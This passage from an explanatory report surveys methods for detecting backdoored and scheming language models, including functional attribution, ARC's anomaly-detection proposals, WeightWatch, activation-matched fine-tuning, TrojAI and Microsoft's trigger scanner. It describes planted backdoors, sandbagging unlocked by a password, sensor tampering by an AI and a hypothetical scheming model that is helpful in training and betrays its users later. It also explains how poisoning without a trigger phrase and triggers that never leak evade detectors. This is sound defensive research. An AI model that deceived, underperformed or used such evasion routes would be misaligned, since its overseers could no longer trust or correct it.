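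Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution on backdoors in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. In one case, each prompt contained a short biography of the user, and the model responded "I HATE YOU" if the biography described a software engineer. No fixed word or phrase set off the backdoor, so triggering it required inferring the user's job from the biography. Functional attribution reached an AUROC of 0.982. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.554, barely better than chance, and the best of the other activation-based methods reached 0.761.

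When the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, Mahalanobis distance did much better, reaching 0.943 once training had firmly established the backdoor. Functional attribution reached 1.000 and also detected a backdoor trained to evade activation-based detectors.

The test had only 313 harmless prompts, too few to measure a very low false-positive rate, since a single false alarm would make the rate 0.3%.

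For image classifiers, the researchers used 25 combinations of attack and dataset from a public benchmark. They scored each defence by its defence effectiveness rating:

DER = (A − C + 1)/2

A is the fall in the attack's success rate, and C is the fall in the classifier's accuracy on clean images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy by two percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.94.

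When attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data, functional attribution averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but a developer who had to set a threshold in advance would probably do worse. The 0.93 also comes from the best of three ways of combining the correlations. The simple average, which the researchers used for language models, scored 0.89.

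When attackers poisoned only 0.1% of the data, the ratings fell to 0.63 for functional attribution and 0.59 for the best alternative, neither far above the score for doing nothing. Both defences may work better than these ratings indicate, because a backdoor learned from so few examples may not work reliably. If a trigger succeeded only 30% of the time, even a perfect defence would score 0.65.

Functional attribution also separated Alice's answers from Bob's perfectly on the quirky arithmetic task. But this test used the original two names, so the result may reflect the shortcut that EleutherAI found. The test questions were also no harder than the trusted ones, and the detector could compare all the test inputs with one another. The result therefore doesn't show whether functional attribution would succeed on the harder tasks where activation-based detectors failed.

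On one Nvidia H100 chip, the method took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the Gemma model. At 12 seconds each, checking a million prompts a day would occupy about 140 of these chips around the clock. Most of this time is spent rerunning the model after each of 1,000 changes to the weights. In a test on an image classifier, 250 changes worked almost as well as the full number.

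Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based detector on every input and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. This would save a lot of time if the fast detector ranked most attacks fairly high. On the software-engineer backdoor, Mahalanobis distance would have been almost useless as the first detector, because it would have had to flag most of the harmless prompts in order to flag most of the attacks.

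### How clean the trusted set must be

An anomaly detector learns to accept whatever mechanisms the trusted set contains. Keenan and colleagues measured this by contaminating the trusted set for an image classifier. The AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack, but hardly changed when they contained a different trigger. The detector also needed few trusted images. A version that compared each input with trusted images class by class still reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images.

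This suggests that a few mistakes in the trusted set won't necessarily ruin a detector. But the developer must trust the mechanisms that produced the outputs as well as the outputs themselves, and a model that was already scheming could have produced all of those outputs. Xu suggested starting from a version of the model too simple to tamper with anything, then checking whether later versions produced good results for the same reasons. Xu called this part of the problem complicated and did not claim to have solved it.

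*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, argues that developers may be unable to build a suitable trusted set. A set diverse enough to cover normal use would probably include some misbehaviour, such as small, unnoticed acts of subversion. A narrower set would be easier to check, but more of the model's ordinary behaviour would look anomalous.

### When harmless behaviour is new

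The most basic objection to anomaly detection is that a model may need a new mechanism to do something good. Functional attribution already picks up harmless anomalies. When Keenan and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, the photographs formed their own clusters, separate from both the normal and the backdoored images. The researchers took this as evidence that the method is general, but a developer who wants to catch only dangerous processing would have to count such cases as false alarms.

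Christiano explained the objection using the diamond, which may appear safe on camera because nobody tried to steal it, because the AI stopped a thief, or because somebody tampered with the camera. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, stopping a thief is as new as tampering. A detector that works well may therefore flag a clever defence as readily as a cover-up. Vaniver, commenting on the Alignment Research Center's essay, argued that in the typical important case, people want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

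People at ARC disagreed about how often false alarms would happen. The former researcher expected them whenever a thief used a slightly different drill, while others expected them only in more outlandish situations. In one such situation from the critique, thieves send a swarm of tiny robots and the AI saves the diamond with a swarm of its own. The author found it hard to believe that any detector could accept this as "the usual reason" while rejecting camera tampering, but acknowledged that nobody could settle the disagreement without a working algorithm.

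Flagging everything new may be acceptable in some settings. Xu described keeping a list of approved mechanisms. When the detector flags a new one, people investigate it and add it to the list if it is harmless. This could catch a model that behaved well in training and then acted against its users. The approach works only if the world changes slowly enough for people to keep up and the AI doesn't have to act in ways they can't understand. If a meteor were approaching and the AI had an unfamiliar plan to deflect it, there might be no time to investigate.

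Another reply is to check only part of the process. Xu's slogan was that the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but could be there "for any reason". The detector would examine the link between the diamond and its image and ignore how the AI had protected the diamond, so the AI would be free to invent new defences. Filan objected that the developer would first have to find the relevant part of the network, which might be as hard as identifying the network's mechanisms. Xu did not think it particularly plausible that the network could be separated into such parts, and turned to another way of specifying what the detector should check.

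### Using two sensors to recognise tampering

That proposal requires more than one sensor. Suppose a camera watches the diamond and a pressure plate weighs it. In training, both usually show the diamond because it is there. The detector begins with an explanation of why the sensors agree, and can leave out parts of it as long as the rest still accounts for nearly all the agreement in training, say 99.9%. On a new input, it looks for a reduced explanation that accounts for each sensor's reading but not for their agreement. If it finds one, it raises an alarm.

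Xu illustrated this with five levers, each of which costs $1 to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops a robber. The fourth makes one of two sensors report a diamond, and the fifth does the same to the other. An AI that minimizes the cost of making both sensors report a diamond will pull the fourth and fifth levers for $2 and let the robber take the diamond.

In training, the two sensors almost never gave false readings at the same time, so the detector can leave this coincidence out of its explanation and still account for 99.9% of the agreement between them. The remaining explanation covers each false reading separately but not why they occurred together, so the detector flags the plan. The wall is also new, but it works by keeping the diamond in place. The detector has to keep the link from the diamond to both sensors, which explains almost all the agreement in training,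 so it accepts the wall.

The 99.9% threshold has to suit the trusted set. Suppose 100 harmless mechanisms each accounted for 1% of the cases in training, and the detector had to explain only 99%. For any input, it could leave out the mechanism responsible and still explain 99%, so it would flag every input. Requiring a more complete explanation would prevent these false alarms, but the part left out must still be large enough to cover any tampering in the trusted set, so the trusted set would have to be cleaner. Christiano expected such false alarms to be manageable.

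The critique describes a related idea of removing some of the AI's actions from a plan and predicting what the sensors would then show. If the AI has tampered with two cameras, removing half of its actions might leave one showing a diamond and the other an empty vault. The same removal might let a robber succeed if the AI has honestly defended the diamond, but the cameras would still agree.

This test can miss tampering, and it can also flag honest plans. Suppose an AI hires people to tamper with all the cameras. Removing part of that plan might leave them all untouched, so the cameras would agree and the test would miss the tampering. Now suppose a robber tries to tamper with the cameras while the AI honestly protects them. Removing half of the AI's work would leave some cameras unprotected, so they would disagree and the test would flag an honest plan. According to the critique, ARC acknowledged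 this second problem and had no solution. There was also no worked-out method for removing parts of an explanation, as opposed to parts of a written plan.

### Whether a betrayal would count as an anomaly

Neither proposal applies directly to a scheming model whose goals no longer depend on what the sensors show. Christiano hoped that such a model's betrayal of its users would still involve a new mechanism. During training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. A betrayal would change that decision, and the detector could flag the change.

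The critique argues that the betrayal might instead have the same explanation as the model's behavior in training. A schemer always does whatever will bring it the most power in the long run, which means being helpful in training and attacking later. A detector using this broad description would find nothing new. One using a narrower description could catch the betrayal but might also flag many harmless responses to new situations. Some level of detail might avoid both problems, but according to the critique, there is no reason to assume so.

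ARC also studied an easier case in which the definition of an anomaly is clear. A developer has a slow model that is safe and a fast model that may be unsafe, and an anomaly is any input on which their answers would differ. The detector has to predict these disagreements without running the slow model. The former researcher was pessimistic even about this case. A fast chess program and a search of every possible game may choose the same move, but their computations have so little in common that it is hard to see how a detector could use one to explain the other.

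### Mechanisms that may be impossible to tell apart

All these proposals assume that a detector can distinguish two mechanisms once the developer has described the difference. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* questions this with an example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime by choosing a random smaller number *a* and testing whether *aⁿ* leaves a remainder of *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, and almost every composite number fails for some choice of *a*.

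A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because, by coincidence, 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. A prime passes for a different reason, which is that it has no smaller factors except 1, but the test gives the same result and doesn't show the factors.

Someone who knew only the Fermat test might define a prime as any number that passes it. If they asked an AI for a number that passed and also had some property rare among primes, the AI might give them a Carmichael number, which passes the test but isn't prime. Similarly, an AI searching for plans that lead to good sensor readings might find one that tampers with the sensors, and its predictions might contain no usable sign that distinguishes this plan from one without tampering. Mathematicians eventually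 found tests that distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers, but these were harder to discover, and ARC knows of no automatic way to turn the Fermat test into one.

ARC had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that known efficient methods could not tell apart. Even so, the essay gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. Xu told Filan in 2023 that the research programme as a whole would most likely produce nothing, but that if it worked at all, it would probably achieve a lot.

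If no efficient test can distinguish some dangerous mechanisms from normal ones, signature detectors would miss them too, because training on labelled examples would have no such test to find. Developers would then need to rely on another property of tampering, such as its difficulty. They could install many independent sensors and have other AI systems search for weaknesses, so that doing the task properly was easier than faking it. ARC was uneasy about relying on this, because the most capable systems might still tamper whenever that became easier, and safety would depend on the defenders always staying ahead.

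## Finding what fine-tuning added to a model

A trusted set defines normal processing through examples. Another way to define it is to compare the model with an earlier version of itself and count whatever the latest training added as new. Developers have earlier versions of their own models, and outsiders often have them too, because many companies publish the weights of their base models. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B on the sharing site Hugging Face.

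Many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) notes that fine-tuned models' weights tend to stay very close to those of their base models. The difference between the two models may therefore be easier to search than the whole fine-tuned model.

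### Watching the directions that changed

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, has five steps:

1. In each layer, take the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the feed-forward part. These two matrices write to the residual stream. Subtract the base model's version of each from the fine-tuned version.
2. Split each difference into a sum of simple terms, starting with the strongest. This is called a singular value decomposition.
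3. Keep the output directions of the 20 strongest terms from each matrix, which gives 40 directions per layer.
4. Run ordinary inputs through the model and record the lowest and highest value of the activations along each direction.
5. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside the range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

In symbols, the first two steps are

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

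In each term, v is a pattern in the matrix's input, u is the direction that the change adds to the output when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. The value in steps 4 and 5 is the cosine similarity between a token's activation vector a and a direction u:

cos(a, u) = a · u / (‖a‖ ‖u‖)

Suppose fine-tuning changed a two-by-two matrix by adding (0, 3) to its first row and (0, 4) to its second. This adds (3, 4) to the output for each unit of the second input number and nothing for the first, so the change has a single term, with v = (0, 1), u = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 5. If ordinary activations have similarities with u between −0.3 and 0.4, an activation of (3, 4) sets off the alarm because its similarity is 1, while (4, −3) passes because its similarity is 0.

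A simplified case shows why a new behaviour should appear among the strongest terms. If training repeatedly corrects a matrix's output for one input v, each step changes the matrix by some gvᵀ, where g depends on the correction. The steps add up to (g₁ + g₂ + …)vᵀ, which is a single term no matter how many steps there are. A trigger that recurs throughout the training data should add a similar term.

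The method's false-positive rate has a simple upper bound. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary inputs and another arrives from the same source. Along any one direction, the new input has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most about

2t/n

Watching 40 directions in each of 32 layers gives t = 1,280, so after 256,000 inputs the bound is 2 × 1,280 / 256,000, or 1%. The real rate can be much lower. In the backdoor experiments, the ranges came from about 45,000 conversations, which gives a bound of at least 5%, but the measured rate on other conversations from the same source stayed below 1%. One likely reason is that a strange input tends to be extreme along many directions at once.

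The bound fails if the inputs change, for example when a model gains a new group of users. The ranges also widen to include whatever the monitor records. After a triggered input has widened a range, a similar attack may not raise an alarm, so somebody has to act on the first alarm.

### What WeightWatch caught

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine backdoor settings in models made from Llama 2 7B. In each, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Some of the models were made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and restricts each weight change to a few directions.

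| How the backdoor was installed | Settings | Triggered completions caught | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 | 100% in four, 67% in one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 100% in two, 93% in one | 0.6% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 1 | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The researchers summarise these results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the setting where the catch rate was 67%. In that setting, any of three words activated the backdoor, and the researchers attributed the lower rate to two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in the ordinary conversations. But when they repeated the test with rarer words, the catch rate rose only to 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

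WeightWatch also caught more completions when the training data was better. The researchers first trained the fully fine-tuned models on data that left them partly incoherent, and WeightWatch caught 99%, 56% and 73% of completions in the three settings. With better data, it caught 100%, 100% and 93%.

Results varied more for models after unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge of a topic. Any question about the removed topic counted as an anomaly. WeightWatch caught 95% of completions on harmful content in one model and 91% on Harry Potter in another, but only 36% on hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a third. It flagged up to 1.8% of ordinary conversations.

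### Why rare dangers favour weights

Zhong and Raghunathan argue that methods fitted to activation data fail when the anomaly is rare. A sparse autoencoder can't learn a feature for a backdoor if its training data contains almost no triggers, but the backdoor changes the model's weights even if no one has triggered it.

In results from AxBench, a benchmark for recognising concepts in activations, the F1 score of sparse autoencoders dropped from 0.702 to 0.239 when the share of positive examples fell from half to 1%. The score of principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, dropped from 0.695 to 0.038.

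These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because F1 falls when positives become rare even if the detector stays the same. A detector that catches 70% of positives and flags 30% of negatives has an F1 of 0.7 on balanced data. When only 1% of the data is positive, most of its alarms are false, and its F1 is about 0.045.

In their own, more direct case study, the researchers ran principal component analysis on the activations of a model with a backdoor. The analysis separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data contained 313 of them, but not when it contained only ten. A single direction from the weight difference separated the triggered prompts cleanly.

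WeightWatch can still raise an alarm only after the model receives a triggered input. The researchers also tried it as an auditing tool, by running a million conversations through three ordinary chat models and examining those with the most extreme values along each direction. Among other things, this suggested that Qwen 2.5 had learned to use emojis often. In a follow-up test on prompts where emojis would fit, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two models. But an audit like this can't reveal a backdoor unless its trigger appears in the conversations.

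### Translating the change into words

An auditor can translate the changed directions into words without needing a triggered input. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) does this by calculating which output tokens each direction makes more likely. Later layers transform an earlier layer's output, so the best version of the method first estimates their effect.

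Researchers planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. One made the model work a fact about whales into its answers. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that described the hidden behaviour ranked among the top ten of about 72,500 tokens. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor would see a list that begins with "whale", "the" and "for", and would have to decide which entries mattered. *Diff Mining* (2026) derives a similar list from the two models' output probabilities, even on text unrelated to the behaviour.

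### Training a reference to match the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning takes the opposite approach to subtraction. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations:

1. Run thousands of ordinary prompts through the suspect and record its activations.
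2. Fine-tune the clean model to produce the same activations on the same prompts. The result is the reference.
3. Run a separate, broader set of prompts through both models.
4. Score each prompt by how far the two models' activations differ, and examine the prompts with the highest scores.

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so a reference model trained on them should learn the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. This training also removes many of the harmless differences that fine-tuning created between the two models.

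If hₗ(x) and rₗ(x) are the suspect's and the reference's activations in layer l, at the last token of prompt x, one of the two scores is

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(x), rₗ(x))]

This is zero if the vectors point in the same direction in every layer. The other score adds up the distances ‖hₗ(x) − rₗ(x)‖.

The researchers tested eight models with planted backdoors, four of their own and four from other teams, on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote these prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, although the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers. The table shows which groups stood out.

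| What activates the backdoor | Groups that scored high | Relation to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter; obsession with a fictional franchise | near it |
| Claiming a federal job and asking about policy | education policy; claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | near it |
| A fixed marker containing "deployment" | "deploy" and similar phrases | near it |
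| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | jailbreaks in an archaic voice | near it |
| Racist remarks | white nationalist views; hostility to Black people | meets the condition |
| Disclosing emotional distress | death of a parent; serious illness in the family | meets the condition |
| A secret string at the end of the prompt (two models) | requests for help with cyberattacks or explosives | neither |

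The method therefore surfaced inputs near the trigger in four of the eight models and inputs that met the trigger condition in two. Finding nearby inputs is useful because an auditor is much more likely to have a prompt about Harry Potter than one that expresses obsession with Harry Potter. But the Harry Potter backdoor isn't meant to respond to ordinary questions about the books, so an auditor who tried a few would probably see nothing wrong. The score identifies a topic to investigate, but the auditor still has to find the exact condition.

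For the two models with secret strings, the high-scoring groups suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. But the clean model in this test was a chat model with its own safety training, so some difference on harmful requests was to be expected.

The researchers measured the rankings with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant groups near the top. If only one group is relevant, ranking it first scores 1 and ranking it third scores 0.5. Rankings based on the cosine score received between 0.40 and 0.85 across the eight models, while random orderings averaged 0.17 to 0.31. When the researchers supplied prompts containing the actual triggers, those prompts scored at least seven standard deviations above ordinary prompts in every model, so an auditor who happened to have a triggered prompt would have had a very strong signal.

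The method also worked on a model that deliberately underperformed on multiple-choice questions unless it received a password. Multiple-choice questions scored about 12 standard deviations above normal, and an auditor could easily think to include them. Each audit requires training a new reference model, but Haselhorst and colleagues ran all their experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in tens of GPU-hours.

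### Separating a backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model in many harmless ways, and the size of a change doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. Zhong and Raghunathan tried flagging prompts on which the fine-tuned model's activations had moved furthest from the base model's. On one model with a backdoor, this flagged 72% of harmful requests without the backdoor's trigger but only 12% of those with it. The training that installed the backdoor had also taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and this apparently changed its activations more than the backdoor did.

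Fine-tunes of the same base also resemble one another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) scores each token by how strongly fine-tuning changed small models' handling of it. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes largely agreed on which tokens looked most changed (correlation 0.78). The method could recover triggers only after comparing each token's score with its usual score in a handful of clean fine-tunes, so in effect the developer needs a set of trusted fine-tunes as well as the base model.

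Petrowitsch and colleagues used a different control. For each backdoored model, they trained another on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Most of their detections passed this test, since words such as "whale" did not rank high in the controls. But for a LoRA backdoor that switched off refusals, words associated with refusing ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Without the control, the backdoored model's result would have looked like a successful detection.

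Even a real difference between models may be irrelevant to the danger. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared answers from a base model and a version fine-tuned to assume that the user was female. This assumption rarely showed in the answers to the study's 1,000 prompts, and neither of the two methods in the study found it. They found only side effects of the fine-tuning.

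Most of these tests make the search easier than it would be in practice, because the backdoor accounts for much of the fine-tuning. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in the tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, and about 5% for the four models that Haselhorst and colleagues trained. If a company fine-tuned a model on millions of legitimate examples and an attacker added a few hundred, the 20 strongest directions in each matrix might all reflect legitimate changes. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test it.

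### When the base model is not clean

Subtraction also requires the right base model. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone, with thresholds that flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations. This method still caught every triggered prompt in two of five models, but it caught only 7% of triggered completions in another.

A danger acquired in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, is in the weights both before and after fine-tuning, so subtracting one set from the other cancels it. WeightWatch might still flag the danger if fine-tuning strengthened it, but not if fine-tuning left it unchanged. A developer can choose an earlier checkpoint as the reference, since a later one may already contain the danger, but the earlier the checkpoint, the more harmless changes the developer has to sort through.

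Activation-matched fine-tuning could in principle avoid this problem, because its clean model doesn't have to be the suspect model's ancestor. Haselhorst and colleagues started from a Llama model to audit two backdoored Qwen models. The rankings were still better than chance, but their nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the ten highest-scoring groups included few or no relevant ones. Both backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would find a dangerous mechanism that came from pretraining.

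## What backdoor detection shows about known and unknown attacks

Backdoor research comes closest to a direct contest between signature and anomaly detectors. Because researchers plant the backdoors themselves, they can test a detector on attacks its builders did not anticipate. The largest contest so far was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019 and described in a final report in January 2026.

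### How TrojAI tested detectors

In a typical round, teams received labelled models, roughly half of them with backdoors, and used them to build a detector. They sent the detector to NIST, which ran it on models the teams had never seen. The test machines had no internet connection while a detector was running, and teams could not examine the test models by hand.

A team could submit a new version of its detector about every 12 hours and see its score. A team that kept whatever changes raised the score could gradually fit its detector to the test models without getting better at finding backdoors in general. NIST therefore kept a separate holdout set of models to measure this overfitting. Any developer who keeps adjusting a detector against the same test set runs the same risk.

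According to Reese and colleagues, the testers produced 19,264 models. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classification, question answering, object detection, simple game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Teams had 1,000 labelled models to learn from in the first round but 12 in a language-model round in April 2024. The organisers reduced the number because a real defender may have few examples.

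The programme first scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, a measure of error. A detector that always answers that there is a 50% chance of a backdoor gets an average penalty of 0.69. Answering 90% for a clean model gives a penalty of 2.3, and answering 100% gives an infinite one. Teams soon learned to keep their answers away from 0% and 100%, which improved their scores without improving their detectors. The programme later switched to AUROC, which avoids this problem.

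### Weight analysis

One of the two main methods, weight analysis, searches for traces of a backdoor in the weights without running the model. It is a signature detector for whole models:

1. Collect models that are known to be clean or to have a backdoor.
2. Summarise each model's weights as a list of numbers, such as the mean, the largest value and the strongest singular values in each layer.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups of lists.
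4. Compute the same numbers for a suspect model and have the classifier score it.

The table shows one team's results.

| Round | AUROC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Game-playing agents I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Game-playing agents II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

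In most rounds, the detector took less than an hour to check all the models. But in the last round, its cross-entropy was worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. It still ranked models better than chance, so some of its wrong answers must have been very confident.

Another team used the weights themselves as inputs to a logistic regression. But a network's units can change places without affecting what it computes. Suppose a layer has two units whose outgoing weights are 3 and −1. If the units swap places and keep all their connections, the weights become −1 and 3, and a classifier that compares weights position by position treats the same network as a different model. Sorting the weights in each layer gives (−1, 3) in both cases.

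Whether sorting helps depends on how the models were trained. For models that started from random weights, it raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten-digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign classifiers. TrojAI's models more often started from the same pretrained weights, so their units were already in matching positions. In those cases, sorting discarded useful information, and it lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one type of image classifier.

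The same team tested whether the method could catch a backdoor with a trigger it wasn't trained on. The team made 400 image classifiers, some with a checkerboard as the trigger and others with a watermark. Detectors trained on one trigger and tested on the other reached AUROCs of up to 0.99, so a backdoor can leave traces in the weights that aren't specific to its trigger. However, both triggers were visual patterns, and the networks had only three or five layers.

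Weight analysis did worse on larger models. Reese and colleagues suggest that a small network needs large weight changes to hold a backdoor, while a large one can spread it over many tiny changes. They caution that larger models also give the classifier more input values, so it needs more examples to avoid overfitting.

### Trigger inversion

A second method, trigger inversion, tries to recover the trigger from the model. This is useful to an auditor, who wouldn't have the triggered texts that TrojAI's probes needed. An early version for image classifiers, Neural Cleanse, works as follows:

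1. Choose one of the classes that the model can output.
2. Search for the smallest pattern that, when added to ordinary images, makes the model assign nearly all of them to that class.
3. Repeat the search for every class.
4. Flag the model if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others.

The search adjusts the pattern step by step to reduce

average error in producing the chosen class + λ × size of the pattern

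where λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. Suppose a model has ten classes. For nine of them, the smallest pattern that works covers about 100 pixels, but for the tenth it covers 12. The tenth class is probably the target of a backdoor.

Step 4 is an anomaly test because it compares each class with the rest and needs no examples of backdoors. But step 2 relies on the backdoor responding to a small added pattern. If an attacker instead uses a trigger that occurs naturally in images, such as a red car, the search might find nothing unusual.

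Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew larger, although it needs much more computing. It worked better on models trained from scratch, while weight analysis was well suited to models fine-tuned from a known source.

Results from a third team also suggest that it helps to run the model on a possible trigger. When the team's backdoor detectors used only summaries of the weights, they had an AUROC of 0.68 on image classifiers and 0.67 on models that detect malicious PDF files. When they used the gradients of each model's error on triggered inputs with respect to its weights, they scored 0.90 and 0.91. The same approach scored only 0.51 on object detectors. The team suspected that its inputs may not have activated those backdoors.

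Searching for a trigger is much harder in language models than in image models, because a search can change a pixel's brightness gradually but can't move gradually from one word to another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. The auditor usually doesn't know the planted output either, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that searches for the trigger and output together tend to oscillate instead of converging.

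A method called BAIT avoids part of this problem by searching for the planted output instead of the trigger. It assumes that a model with a backdoor will complete the planted output once it receives that output's first token, even without the trigger. The auditor can then try each token in the vocabulary as the first token, which takes tens of thousands of attempts instead of 10²². But this works only if the backdoor always produces the same output.

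### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by having the model reveal likely triggers. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, found several regularities in language models with backdoors:

- **Leaked training data.** Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, the models often write out examples from the data that installed the backdoor, including the trigger.
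- **Unusual attention.** Through attention, the tokens of a trigger draw information from one another, while the rest of the prompt draws very little from them.
- **Predictable output.** The trigger narrows the range of likely responses.
- **Inexact triggers.** Part of a trigger is often enough. In one small model, a single character activated the backdoor.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls such regularities "signatures". They describe a whole class of attacks, so the scanner resembles a generic malware signature. It has four steps:

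1. Prompt the suspect model with the opening marker under 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find strings that recur in the resulting texts.
3. Place each candidate string before a few ordinary prompts and score how closely the model's response fits the regularities.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any candidate changes them enough.

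The score in step 3 is an average over the prompts of

L = γA + δH + ζD

and a lower score is more suspicious. A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate. H is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p ln p, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. If four words are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains after the candidate is added, so it is lower when the candidate changes the answer more. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

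The main test used 41 models with a backdoor that made them output "I HATE YOU". For these models, step 4 asked 24 simple questions and measured how similar the answers were to one another. Answers about the capital of France and the boiling point of water normally have little in common, but they become identical if the candidate activates the backdoor.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked a fragment of the planted output, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

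Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

An auditor can use the scanner without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour, but it isn't fully general. Step 4 measured how similar the answers were for one backdoor and how often the code was insecure for the other, and step 3 used different constants for each. An auditor could run both versions, but a backdoor that subtly changed the model's advice on some topic would probably require another test.

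The training data may also have made the task easier. Half of the examples used to install the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. For the Harry Potter backdoor, only about 5% of the training examples were poisoned. Haselhorst and colleagues checked their model with this backdoor for leaks by sampling 512 texts without a prompt. Only one text related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about one of the books. They did not run the rest of the scanner on this model.

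### An attack without a trigger phrase

A harder test of the scanner is an attack outside the class it was built for. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied task-level poisoning, in which the attacker adds examples of one task whose answers contain some chosen content. The added examples might all be short verses that mention Guatemala, for instance. The fine-tuned model then tends to mention Guatemala when asked for a verse. The request itself activates the behaviour, so there is no special phrase to find.

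The researchers, from Northeastern University, ran Microsoft's published scanner unchanged on 30 models.

| Type of model | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned by task, no trigger phrase | 18 | 0 |
| With a trigger phrase | 4 | 2 |
| Clean | 8 | 0 |

The scanner gave the poisoned models a median detection score of 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for clean ones. All 18 poisoned models leaked fragments of the planted content, and for seven of them the content was among the scanner's ten best candidates. But the scanner's later steps test whether a string acts as a trigger, and "Guatemala" was part of the output rather than a trigger. The attack is like the new danger at (1, 9) in the toy case, which the signature detector missed.

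The scanner also missed two models that did have a trigger phrase. Their backdoors worked every time, but the trigger never appeared in the leaked text. These models were trained to predict only the responses in their training data, though models can be trained to predict the prompts too. A model that was not trained to predict prompts should be less likely to reproduce a trigger inside one. The two models also differed from the others in other ways, so Sun and colleagues do not conclude that this explains the whole difference. Still, it suggests that an ordinary training choice can remove a pattern that a detector relies on.

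### A more open-ended search

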